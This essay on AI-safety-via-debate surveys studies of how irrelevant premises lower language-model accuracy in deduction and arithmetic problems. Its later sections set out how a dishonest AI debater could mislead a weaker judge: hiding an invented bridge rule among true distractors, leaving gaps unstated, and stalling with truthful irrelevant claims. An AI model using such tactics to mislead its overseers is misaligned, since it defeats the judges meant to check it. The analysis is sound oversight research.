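In one of the printed problems, a supposed distractor is actually relevant. The rules listed in proof order take two steps to derive that a character called Alice is "thoxe", but a rule near the end of the list derives it in one step from two facts given about her. This rule is relevant by the minimal-subset definition because it belongs to a second, shorter proof. The error doesn't distort the scores, since any valid proof counts, but it shows that a generator's count of distractors can be too high.

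When the proof needed only four rules, GPT-4-turbo still scored at least 97% with ten distractors. This held when the rules were in proof order, in reverse order and, on average, when they were shuffled. Even in 2024, then, distractors seriously reduced accuracy only when the proof required a lot of reasoning.

### Connected distractors in 2026

Zheng and colleagues tested eight model configurations available around March 2026. For each distractor, their generator randomly either alters a needed rule or writes a new one around a term from the chain. A rule written from scratch introduces one to four new terms, and it may be a claim that something with certain properties exists rather than a claim about everything. Every distractor shares vocabulary with the needed rules, but its new terms prevent it from providing another route to the answer.

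The required reasoning is also long, at 5 to 20 steps, and the rules can join several conditions with "and" or "or". Models choose between True, False and Unknown, so guessing scores about 33%. Each score below comes from 576 problems. All the models except the two marked "reasoning off" reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors | Change from 0 to 20 (points) |
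|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 91.0% | 89.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 73.1% | 66.2% | −21.5 |
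| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 62.0% | 50.4% | −26.4 |

Connected distractors still lowered every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. The best two models lost little accuracy, although their errors increased a lot in relative terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2 wrong answers to 7, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning went from 11 to 21. Gemini's counts are too small to support a strong conclusion.

DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.5 points with reasoning off and 2.6 with it on, which suggests that reasoning protects a model. Reasoning isn't enough by itself, because Qwen3-32B also reasons at length and lost more than any other model.

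The filler-text check mentioned earlier used Qwen3-32B. Adding 600 tokens of unimportant text to the problems without distractors lowered the model's accuracy by one point, from 76.7% to 75.7%, while adding 20 distractors of about the same total length lowered it by 26 points. Length alone therefore explains very little of the damage. But the filler was obviously unimportant, so a model could skip it. The check doesn't separate the effect of the distractors' connections to the needed rules from the effort of reading 20 more rules that might matter.

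In one failure that Zheng and colleagues describe, the correct answer depends on first deriving that every food item in the problem is perishable. Qwen3-32B answered correctly without distractors. With 15 distractors, it failed to derive this from the needed premises, considered that some foods might not be perishable, and answered Unknown. It did not draw a false conclusion from a distractor.

Some answers also changed from wrong to right when distractors appeared. The paper suggests that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. That may be so, but the researchers took one response per problem and ran several of the models at a setting that makes responses vary between runs. Some answers would have switched in each direction by chance. The overall decline is therefore more informative than the individual switches.

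### Up to 128 disconnected rules

Islam and colleagues ran their test on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All fit on a single consumer graphics card. Each problem had a fixed four-step chain, disconnected distractors, and random strings as symbols. The number of distractors doubled from 1 to 128, with 20 problems at each level. A model's "breaking point" was the first level at which it scored below 95%, and testing usually stopped there.

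Nine of the sixteen models never broke, and five broke only at 128 distractors. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% at 32 distractors, and DeepSeek-R1 14B had the worst result, 65% at 64. Models trained to reason at length did no better as a group than models trained to answer directly.

With only 20 problems per level, though, individual breaking points are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's 65% is 13 correct answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%, and one of the misses was a response that the scoring program couldn't read. Two misses at any level count as breaking, so a model with 97% accuracy regardless of the number of distractors would still have about a 64% chance of breaking somewhere between 1 and 128. Still, failures cluster at 128, which suggests that the largest number of distractors does have some effect.

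A bigger problem is that the correct answer in this part of the benchmark is always True, so a model that answered True to everything would score 100%. The queried symbol also appears as the conclusion of one rule, and no rule denies it, so a model can use the kind of shortcut that Saparov and He blocked in PrOntoQA. Adding disconnected rules doesn't block this shortcut, because they don't mention the queried symbol.

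The contradiction problems, where only Indeterminate counts as correct, make this worry more serious. Of the seven models trained to answer directly, six scored zero and the seventh was right once in 320 attempts. The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Islam and colleagues conclude that contradictions are a far more serious weakness than distractors.

That is a fair description of the scores, but a habit of answering True would also produce high scores with distractors and zeros with contradictions. Some of the models made mistakes on the distractor problems, so they clearly didn't always answer True, but a milder version of the worry still applies to them. A model that finds a chain from the given fact to the question and ignores everything else will resist distractors very well, and for the same reason it will miss a premise that contradicts the chain. Good performance with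 distractors could therefore reflect either sound judgment about relevance or inattention to the other premises, and problems in which those premises never matter can't distinguish the two.

### Better models or easier distractors?

None of these studies tested the older and newer models on the same problems, so any comparison is indirect. The answer also seems to differ between the two 2026 benchmarks.

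The small losses at the top of Zheng and colleagues' results probably reflect better models. Their problems have connected distractors and long chains, a combination that hurt GPT-4-turbo badly in 2024. Ten distractors lowered GPT-4-turbo's score by 39 points on 12-rule proofs in the most convenient order, but lowered the score of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning by less than one point on problems of 5 to 20 steps in random order. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because Chen and colleagues required a valid proof and the 2026 benchmark checks only the label. Scoring is unlikely to explain all of it, because a model can't reach 97% by guessing among three labels.

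The mild results in Islam and colleagues' benchmark are much weaker evidence of progress. GPT-4-turbo could already handle four-rule proofs with ten distractors that shared terms with the chain. Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128 disconnected distractors, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points with 20 connected ones. The longer chains and extra labels may explain part of that loss, but the smaller model's perfect score can't be a sign that it resists irrelevant premises better in general.

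In deduction problems, premise 1 holds for some solvers and barely holds for others. Irrelevant rules reduce accuracy most when they connect to the chain, the proof is long, and the solver is weak or answers without working through the problem. A debate judge is usually weaker than the debaters by design, so the lower rows of the 2026 results are a better guide to its unaided performance than the top rows.

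## Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems, and what longer reasoning changes

Common sense can help a solver with arithmetic word problems, unlike deduction puzzles about invented categories. Someone working out how much Maria spends on soap can guess that her neighbour's shampoo doesn't matter. If irrelevant sentences still cause errors in these problems, premise 1 doesn't depend on strange vocabulary. The later studies also test whether longer reasoning makes a model harder or easier to distract, which matters for a judge that can think before choosing a winner.

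### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues started from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths problems. They chose 100 problems that could be solved with at least one of their prompting methods, 60 of which need only two steps. They made variants of each problem by inserting one irrelevant sentence, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 variants.

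In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The question is how old Jessica is now, and the answer is 24. The inserted sentence is about Claire's father, who was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. This is a connected distractor. You can use it to work out that the father is now 32 and was 14 when Claire was born, but you don't need it to find Jessica's age.

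Shi and colleagues separately varied the inserted sentence's topic, the person it mentions and the size of its number. In a problem about Jeanne buying tickets for fairground rides, an on-topic sentence gives the number of kilometres someone rides to the bus station, and an off-topic one gives someone's shoe size. The person can be "Jeanne's neighbor" or an unrelated Ada. The number can be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

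They scored each prompting method in three ways:

- Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the method answers correctly.
- Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which the method answers every variant correctly.
- Normalised accuracy is either of these divided by the method's accuracy on the original problems.

Suppose a method attempts four base problems with five variants each:

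| Base problem | Correct on the original? | Variants correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| B | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| C | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| D | No | 1 of 5 |

The method gets 14 of 20 variants right, so its micro accuracy is 70%. It gets every variant right only for problem A, so its macro accuracy is 25%. Its accuracy on the original problems is 75%. The method can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the measure, since its normalised micro accuracy is 70/75, or 93%, and its normalised macro accuracy is 25/75, or 33%.

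The real results show the same contrast. Most of the tests used Codex, an OpenAI model, on a random sample of 4,000 variants. With one worked example and step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95 of the 100 original problems and 72.4% of the variants, but it solved every variant of only 6 problems. The best of the basic methods was least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks a problem into smaller questions. With this method, Codex solved 94 of the original problems, 77.5% of the variants, and every variant of 18 problems.

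Shi and colleagues report that the model consistently solved no more than 18% of the problems it could solve at first. But that figure is 18 out of all 100 base problems. Out of the 94 the model could solve at first, the normalised figure is 19.1%.

Macro accuracy is a severe test because the sample contains about 40 variants of each problem. A model that got 99% of variants right, with random errors, would score only about 67% (0.99 to the power of 40). Adding variants would lower the score even if the model stayed the same. This severity is useful for debate, because a dishonest debater needs to find only one irrelevant sentence that misleads the judge.

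The following table gives Codex's micro accuracy for each kind of inserted sentence. In the last column, Codex solves the problem by writing a short Python program.

| Inserted sentence | Step-by-step | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 63.1% | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| Off topic | 80.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% |
| Name overlaps with the problem | 68.3% | 77.0% | 50.7% |
| Name doesn't overlap | 76.6% | 78.2% | 58.4% |
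| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Number of different size | 74.6% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

Topic has by far the largest effect, at 13 to 19 points. An overlapping name lowers scores by about 8 points with two of the methods and 1 point with the third. Number size makes a 4-point difference in the step-by-step column and almost none in the others. These results broadly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that overlap in wording matters and that the numbers make no notable difference.

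In the problem about Maria, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The irrelevant detail is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, Codex applied the 10 to Maria's soap and answered $960. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it didn't use the 10 but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and answered $96. So a distractor can do harm even when the solver uses nothing from it, as seemed possible in the deduction problem about Polly.

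Mirzadeh and colleagues later tested models with a similar insertion, which they called a "NoOp" clause. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and they argued that models solve word problems by matching patterns instead of reasoning (*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, 2026). The scores alone can't show this, because a solver that reasons can also misjudge which quantities matter.

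### Choosing the wrong path or miscalculating

A model can get a GSM-IC variant wrong by picking the wrong quantities or by making an arithmetic mistake. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, GSM-DC, to separate the two. Its generator builds a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. The generator fixes the path to the answer, attaches distractor nodes elsewhere, and turns the whole graph into sentences.

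In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, so 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. The benchmark keeps numbers small by using only remainders after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, which is unrelated to these three quantities. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as their sum. A solver can compute that sum correctly, but it doesn't help find the answer.

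Since the generator knows the path, a program can check each solution in two ways. Path accuracy requires the solver to use every necessary dependency and no irrelevant quantities. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both lost 24 points, but this was a much larger share of GPT-4.1's initial accuracy. The scores are low even with one distractor, perhaps because of the unusual arithmetic or the strict checking.

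Step accuracy also probably overstates the harm to a judge. A checker that forbids extraneous quantities would fail a solver for computing the number of Seafood Supermarkets, even if its final answer was correct. A judge who did the same extra computation and still reached the correct answer would pick the right debater. Yang and colleagues note that final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high.

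They also report that distractors do more harm on problems that take more steps, as in the deduction studies. They say the error rate grows in proportion to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. But the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect on five-step problems. An exponent of 0.49 would nearly quadruple the error rate between one distractor and fifteen, while the accuracies above imply that the error rate rises only from 57% to 81%, or an exponent of about 0.13.

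The evidence on path and calculation comes from a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Yang and colleagues trained on problems either without distractors or with them. They then tested both versions on problems with distractors. On problems of up to 15 steps, their scores imply this breakdown:

| Outcome | Trained without distractors | Trained with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | 58.7% | 25.3% |
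| Right path, wrong calculation | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Everything right | 35.9% | 73.2% |

Most errors come from taking the wrong path, including about 92% of errors in the version trained without distractors. That version seldom finds the right path, and when it does, it miscalculates in 13% of solutions, compared with 2% for the other version. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant material disrupts arithmetic as well as the choice of path.

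The effect on calculation is the weaker of the two findings because it rests on a comparison of two models with different training, and the second may have become better at arithmetic in long problems. A cleaner test would compare one model's calculation errors on the same problems with and without distractors. On problems of 16 steps or more, where both versions usually fail, the gap between path and step accuracy almost disappears.

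### Which irrelevant quantities do most harm

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compared kinds of distractor more finely, using arithmetic problems in Bangla. Suppose that Karim has 18 mangoes, gives away 10, and wants to know how many are left. In their scheme, you could add three kinds of sentence to this invented problem:

- A related-entity distractor gives a quantity of the same thing that belongs to someone else, such as his sister's 14 mangoes.
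- An orthogonal-attribute distractor gives another property of the same objects, such as the weight of each mango.
- A null-effect event is something that leaves the total unchanged, such as Karim planning to buy five more mangoes and then deciding not to.

Al Nazi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write irrelevant sentences for 1,250 existing problems. GPT-4.1 and a Bangla-speaking reviewer then checked that the answers hadn't changed, which left 3,685 new problems with an average of 2.7 distractors each. Because the sentences refer to people and things already in the problem, a solver can't discard them just for being off topic.

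Related-entity distractors caused the most errors, with error rates from 46% to 94% across the groups of models, compared with 24% to 81% for extra attributes and 27% to 86% for events without effect. This fits the GSM-IC results, where a sentence about "Maria's neighbor" was harder than one about a stranger. The weight of a mango is easy to rule out because it is in the wrong units for the question. To exclude the sister's mangoes, which are in the right units, a solver has to keep track of whose they are.

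The next table shows accuracy for some of the models on problems from the two source collections, before and after adding distractors. The two Qwen 3 models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | MGSM | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% → 13.7% | 53.7% → 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 82.8% → 62.9% | 78.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 88.0% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 66.9% |

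The reasoning models were much more accurate than the standard models, but they still lost 14 to 20 points. They also used about five times as many tokens. Measuring how many tokens distractors add requires comparing the same model on problems with and without them. With distractors, Qwen 3 8B's output rose from about 2,070 to 3,660 tokens per problem on MGSM, and from about 1,800 to 3,530 on MSVAMP.

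The distractors made these models reason for almost twice as long and still get more answers wrong. Some of the lost accuracy might come from the limit of 7,168 output tokens, since a model that reaches the limit can't finish its answer. The models are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and such models handle Bangla less well than English. The losses therefore may not be the same size for a stronger judge that reads English.

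### Distractors that resemble the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested larger reasoning models on eleven existing datasets, most of them not mathematical. Each question came alone or with a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

Lee and colleagues' headline result is a drop of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a small model and uses the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which one very low score can drag down. The model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on one customer-service task. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, it fell from 41.0% to 26.7%, a much smaller relative drop but still a serious one.

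These are the AIME results for four stronger models:

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |

Every kind of added text lowered every model's score. On these problems, though, the passages written to resemble the question were clearly the most harmful only for DeepSeek-R1, and they were the least harmful for gpt-oss-120b. AIME has just 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points mean little.

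The effect of similarity is clearer when Lee and colleagues pool their results. They measured how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question, sorted the pairs into five groups, and found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. Lee and colleagues infer that a model uses the extra tokens to check whether a similar passage is useful, and often gets this wrong.

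That explanation is plausible, but the groups probably differ in more than similarity. A passage written to resemble a question will tend to be in the top group, and a random document in the bottom one. The results may therefore partly reflect whether someone designed the text to mislead. The comparison is still useful for debate, because a dishonest debater writes for the specific question.

### Whether it helps to think longer

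Reasoning protected DeepSeek V3.2 from most of the harm that distractor rules did in deduction problems. But Lee and colleagues report that answers with longer reasoning were less accurate. This doesn't show that the length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already likely to answer wrongly.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tried to separate these explanations with a very easy task. In a typical prompt, they stated that you have an apple and an orange and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. They inserted one to five distractors, such as probability statements or snippets of Python code, between the statement and the question.

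They compared reasoning of different lengths in two ways. In the "natural" set-up, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the "controlled" set-up, they asked for more or less reasoning, for example with the words "don't think" or "think harder" and a token budget. The controlled set-up gives better evidence of cause and effect because it intervenes on the length.

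With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both the natural and controlled set-ups. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled set-up. In the natural set-up with five numerical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. When the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy stayed flat, so confusion probably caused its long answers rather than the other way round.

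OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the numerical distractors, and with code distractors it improved as its controlled reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning therefore harms some models, but the effect isn't general. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM-IC stayed high however long the models reasoned.

The difference between tasks helps to reconcile these results with the deduction studies. Counting an apple and an orange doesn't take a long argument, so further reasoning mainly gives the model chances to abandon the correct answer. A 15-step proof is impossible without intermediate steps, so the benefit of working through it can outweigh the extra exposure to distractors. Al Nazi and colleagues' problems are somewhere in between. The reasoning models they tested were much more accurate than the standard ones, but distractors still lowered the reasoning models' accuracy and increased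 their token use.

If a debate judge can already see the right answer, a long review of everything the debaters wrote might make its decision worse. Otherwise, it needs to reason, and it will have to deal with the distractors as it does.

### Why models use what they don't need

Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Often a model considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. This may be a habit from training, since most exam-style problems contain only the information needed to solve them. Shi and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks differ in this way from real situations, where people have to work out what matters. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy somewhat, which suggests that the habit accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

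Another proposed mechanism works at the level of single words. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a language model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. They placed a sentence about bananas, a sentence about the capital of Canada, or a single random word such as "Promotion" before a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" In each case, the word from the earlier text became a more probable answer, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

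The starting probabilities were tiny, between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so this is less alarming than it sounds. On questions about capital cities, distracting text moved the wrong capital from an average rank of about 1,757 among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next words to about 38, while the right capital stayed first. The model's scores imply that the wrong capital became about 20 times more probable relative to the right one but remained about 2,000 times less probable.

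Niu and colleagues also found that 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, seemed to cause the effect for capital cities. When they switched these heads off, the wrong capital fell back to a rank of about 1,290 even with the distracting text present.

Entrainment could explain why Codex wrote "10 months" in the soap problem, but it can't fully explain the arithmetic errors. The 2, the 8 and the year are also in the prompt, so they should get the same kind of boost as the 10, and entrainment alone doesn't explain why the model would pick the wrong quantity. Entrainment also doesn't explain the $96 answer, which contains nothing from the inserted sentence.

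Measurements of attention provide some indirect support for a broader account. Lee and colleagues ran a small Qwen reasoning model on Gema and colleagues' counting problems and found that it attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. But a model may attend to a distractor in order to reject it, so this correlation doesn't show whether the attention or the mistake came first.

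*Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured entrainment in two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models resisted meaningful distractors better but were more prone to copy meaningless tokens. If the trend continues in much larger models, a strong judge should have less trouble with a debater's sentences than with gibberish, but the study's range of model sizes is too narrow to establish that.

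### When a distraction helps

Niu and colleagues found that a related but uninformative sentence can make the right answer more probable. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football". When the prompt also included the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", it favored "Spanish". That sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it shows that the expected answer is the name of a language.

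*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines distraction as the change, whether up or down, that some context makes in the average log-probability of a response's tokens. Distraction in the ordinary sense is the case where the context lowers that average for a correct response.

An irrelevant sentence can even help by accident, although chance could explain the cases in Zheng and colleagues' results. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) used a better method to separate real effects from chance. It sampled 20 answers to each question alone and 20 with meaningless text in front of it, then subtracted the change expected from random variation.

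They distinguish the average change in accuracy from what they call instability, the average size of the change per question, regardless of direction. If added text lowers a model's chance of success on one question from 90% to 50% and raises it on another from 50% to 90%, the average change across the two questions is zero and the instability is 40 percentage points.

Irrelevant text can raise or lower a model's score. Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points. In most other cases the average barely changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

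### Frontier models of 2026

No frontier model released in 2026 has results on GSM-IC, GSM-DC or the Bangla problems. The strongest models in those tests are from the GPT-4.1 generation, and *Lost in the Noise* tests models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zheng and colleagues' deduction benchmark is still the closest evidence on how newer models handle planted premises.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on maths problems disguised by changes to the text, such as writing the words vertically. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. These refusals largely explain its drop. The benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise an irrelevant quantity.

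Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off. Meaningless text changed its average accuracy by less than one point on each of four question sets. But on the tenth of questions where it did worst, its accuracy fell by 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and by 12 on GPQA. GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

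A language model annotated GPT-5.4's answers and classified 62% of the errors introduced on MMLU-Pro as mistakes of calculation. This gives some support to Yang and colleagues' weaker finding, that extra text can cause mistakes in the calculation as well as in the choice of quantities. The support comes from a model far larger than the one they trained.

For arithmetic, premise 1 is well established for older and smaller models but untested for the strongest current ones. A high average score from those models would not be enough to reject it, because a dishonest debater benefits from the questions on which a judge is most easily misled. The debater might struggle to find those questions, though. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the effect of added text on a question in one model was essentially uncorrelated with its effect in another. If the same is true of meaningful sentences, a debater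 can't work out what will mislead a judge by testing other models.

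## What a dishonest debater can do with irrelevant premises

Premise 3 of the argument is that a dishonest debater can choose and place irrelevant premises to its advantage. The distractors in the studies so far came from generators and researchers, and weren't designed to persuade a judge of a particular wrong answer. A dishonest debater has to get from true premises to a false conclusion, and in a deduction problem logic restricts how it can do that. This restriction also makes the honest debater's reply easier, which bears on premise 4.

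### Why every proof of the wrong answer has a gap

If the premises *P* are consistent and entail the right answer, *C*, a dishonest debater cannot pick out some of them, *S*, that entail not-*C*. Adding premises never takes away a conclusion, so if *S* entailed not-*C*, *P* would too. *P* would then entail both *C* and not-*C*, which would make it inconsistent. This holds however many irrelevant premises the problem contains.

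A debater defending the wrong answer must therefore take at least one invalid step or invent a premise. Irrelevant premises can hide this flaw, but the argument still depends on it.

In the Max problem, the right answer is that Max is not fruity. A debater who has to defend "fruity" might argue:

> Max is a tumpus, so a dumpus; dumpuses are yumpuses; yumpuses are fruity.

Max is a tumpus and a dumpus, and the problem includes the rule that yumpuses are fruity. Only the middle claim has no support. It also contradicts the premises, which entail that Max is a dumpus but not a yumpus.

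Without the distractors, the debater would have had to invent a claim like "tumpuses are fruity". Its full argument would then have had three claims, two of them true, and the false one would have been about fruit, which the judge is looking out for. With the distractors, four of the five claims are true. The false one connects two categories the judge has already seen, has the same form as the real rules, and mentions neither Max nor fruit.

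The two connected distractors leave the debater only one rule to invent. "Every tumpus is a dumpus" shows that Max is a dumpus, and "every yumpus is fruity" would give the wrong answer if Max were a yumpus, so the debater only has to claim that every dumpus is a yumpus. "Every zumpus is a lorpus" doesn't help, because using it would take two invented rules.

More connected distractors give the debater more places to put the bridge. In the branching problem described earlier, a solver could derive 120 facts about Max. If ten categories led to the wrong answer, the debater would have 1,200 possible bridges and could choose the one it expected this judge to accept. Premise 3 is plausible in this sense.

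The restriction depends on the rules having no exceptions. In the Tweety example, a debater can argue, without inventing anything, that Tweety flies by leaving out the higher-priority rule about penguins. The honest debater then has to supply the missing rule rather than point to a false claim.

### When "unknown" is a possible answer

If the judge can also choose Unknown, a dishonest debater can argue that no proof exists. In the original Max problem, it could say that Max is a wumpus, a tumpus and a dumpus, that neither rule about fruit mentions any of these categories, and that nothing makes Max a yumpus. These claims are all true, but the debater never mentions rompuses and so reaches the false conclusion that the answer is Unknown.

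This is a good use of irrelevant premises, but it is easy to answer. The honest debater presents the four premises that settle the question, and the judge checks the steps between them without needing to consider dumpuses or yumpuses.

The honest debater has a harder job when Unknown is the right answer, as it is if we delete "no rompus is fruity" from the problem. If the dishonest debater again argues that dumpuses are yumpuses, objecting to that step defeats only one argument, and there might be a better one. To show that the question is open, the honest debater can describe two situations that satisfy all six remaining premises, one in which Max is fruity and one in which he isn't. The judge must then check each premise in both situations. That makes twelve checks, six of which concern planted distractors, and adding 128 disconnected rules would add 256 more. Here irrelevant premises do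 increase the work of verifying the honest side's case, although each check is simple.

### What it costs to reply

A debater can identify the bad step in the argument about Max in one line, by pointing out that no premise establishes that dumpuses are yumpuses. The judge can confirm this by reading the seven premises.

Proving that a premise is irrelevant can take much longer. To show that "every tumpus is a dumpus" doesn't matter, the honest debater has to trace everything that follows from being a dumpus. In the Max problem nothing does, but if three rules led from "dumpus" and three more from each result, for three levels, there would be 39 further facts to check. A debater that tried to prove every distractor irrelevant could spend its whole speech on something its opponent had introduced in one sentence.

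When rules have no exceptions, the honest debater can usually present its own proof, point out the gap in its opponent's, and ignore the rest. So in theory, premise 4 fails for problems like this one, as long as the honest debater has room for the proof and the judge checks it.

A dishonest debater can make the gap in its argument harder to name by leaving it unstated. It could argue that Max is a dumpus and yumpuses are fruity, so Max is fruity, without ever saying that Max is a yumpus. Both premises are true, so its opponent can't quote a false one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this problem "misleading implications" and describe it from experiments in which people debated physics questions. In their structured format, each debater made several claims and the debate continued on one of them, so an honest debater who had to pick a claim could not attack the overall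 impression that a set of true claims created.

Their remedy was to add a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have claimed in that round. The honest debater can choose to continue on that question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a similar idea, debating whether someone is arguing fairly, may produce a question that is harder to judge than the original. The extra question is easy in the Max example because the judge only has to notice that nothing connects dumpuses to yumpuses.

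A reader commenting on *Debate update* proposed a simpler rule. Each debater writes out its full argument in advance, and the opponent can quote any passage and call it unsupported. The passage's author must then produce the sentences that support it. In the Max debate, the dishonest debater would have to show a link between dumpuses and yumpuses, so the judge wouldn't have to search for one. The response was that this works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down, which includes logic puzzles but excludes many of the questions people hope to settle by debate.

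### Stalling

Even a debater with a good reply can run out of time to give it. Kovařík and Carey study this with a simple model called a feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters argue about the value of some function *f* of those features. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals the value of one feature. They can't lie, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would expose a lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for the features, updates them correctly, and ends with an expected value for *f*.

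If *f* depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater can reveal them all, so the judge learns the right answer whatever the opponent does. With *N* + 1 features, this can fail. Suppose the answer is 1 if *N* + 1 particular features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. All of them do equal 1, but the judge initially thinks this is extremely unlikely for each. The honest debater can reveal only *N* of them, and the dishonest debater spends every turn truthfully revealing features that are irrelevant to the question. The judge's estimate stays at practically 0 when the right answer is 1, which is about as large as the error can be.

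Those truths had no effect on the judge. They just allowed the dishonest debater to take its turns without helping its opponent. Kovařík and Carey make this exact for debates in which each argument is independent evidence about a yes-or-no question. The judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) start at *p*₀ and then add up:

log-odds = *p*₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + ev*ₙ*

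Each ev*ⱼ* is the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of the revealed value if the answer is yes over its likelihood if the answer is no. For an irrelevant argument, the two likelihoods are equal, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An ideal judge would therefore treat the argument as a pass, and a skilled debater would use it only after running out of better ones.

Stalling is more harmful because it forces the opponent to respond. Kovařík and Carey multiply *f* by a function *S*(*x*, *y*) of two extra features. *S* is 0 if *x* = 1 and *y* is not 1, and 1 otherwise. They call *x* = 1 an "unlikely problem" and *y* = 1 an "equally unlikely fix". Suppose both are true. At first the judge reasonably ignores *S* because the problem is so unlikely. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix,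 which restores the estimate. This uses up a round without teaching the judge anything about *f*.

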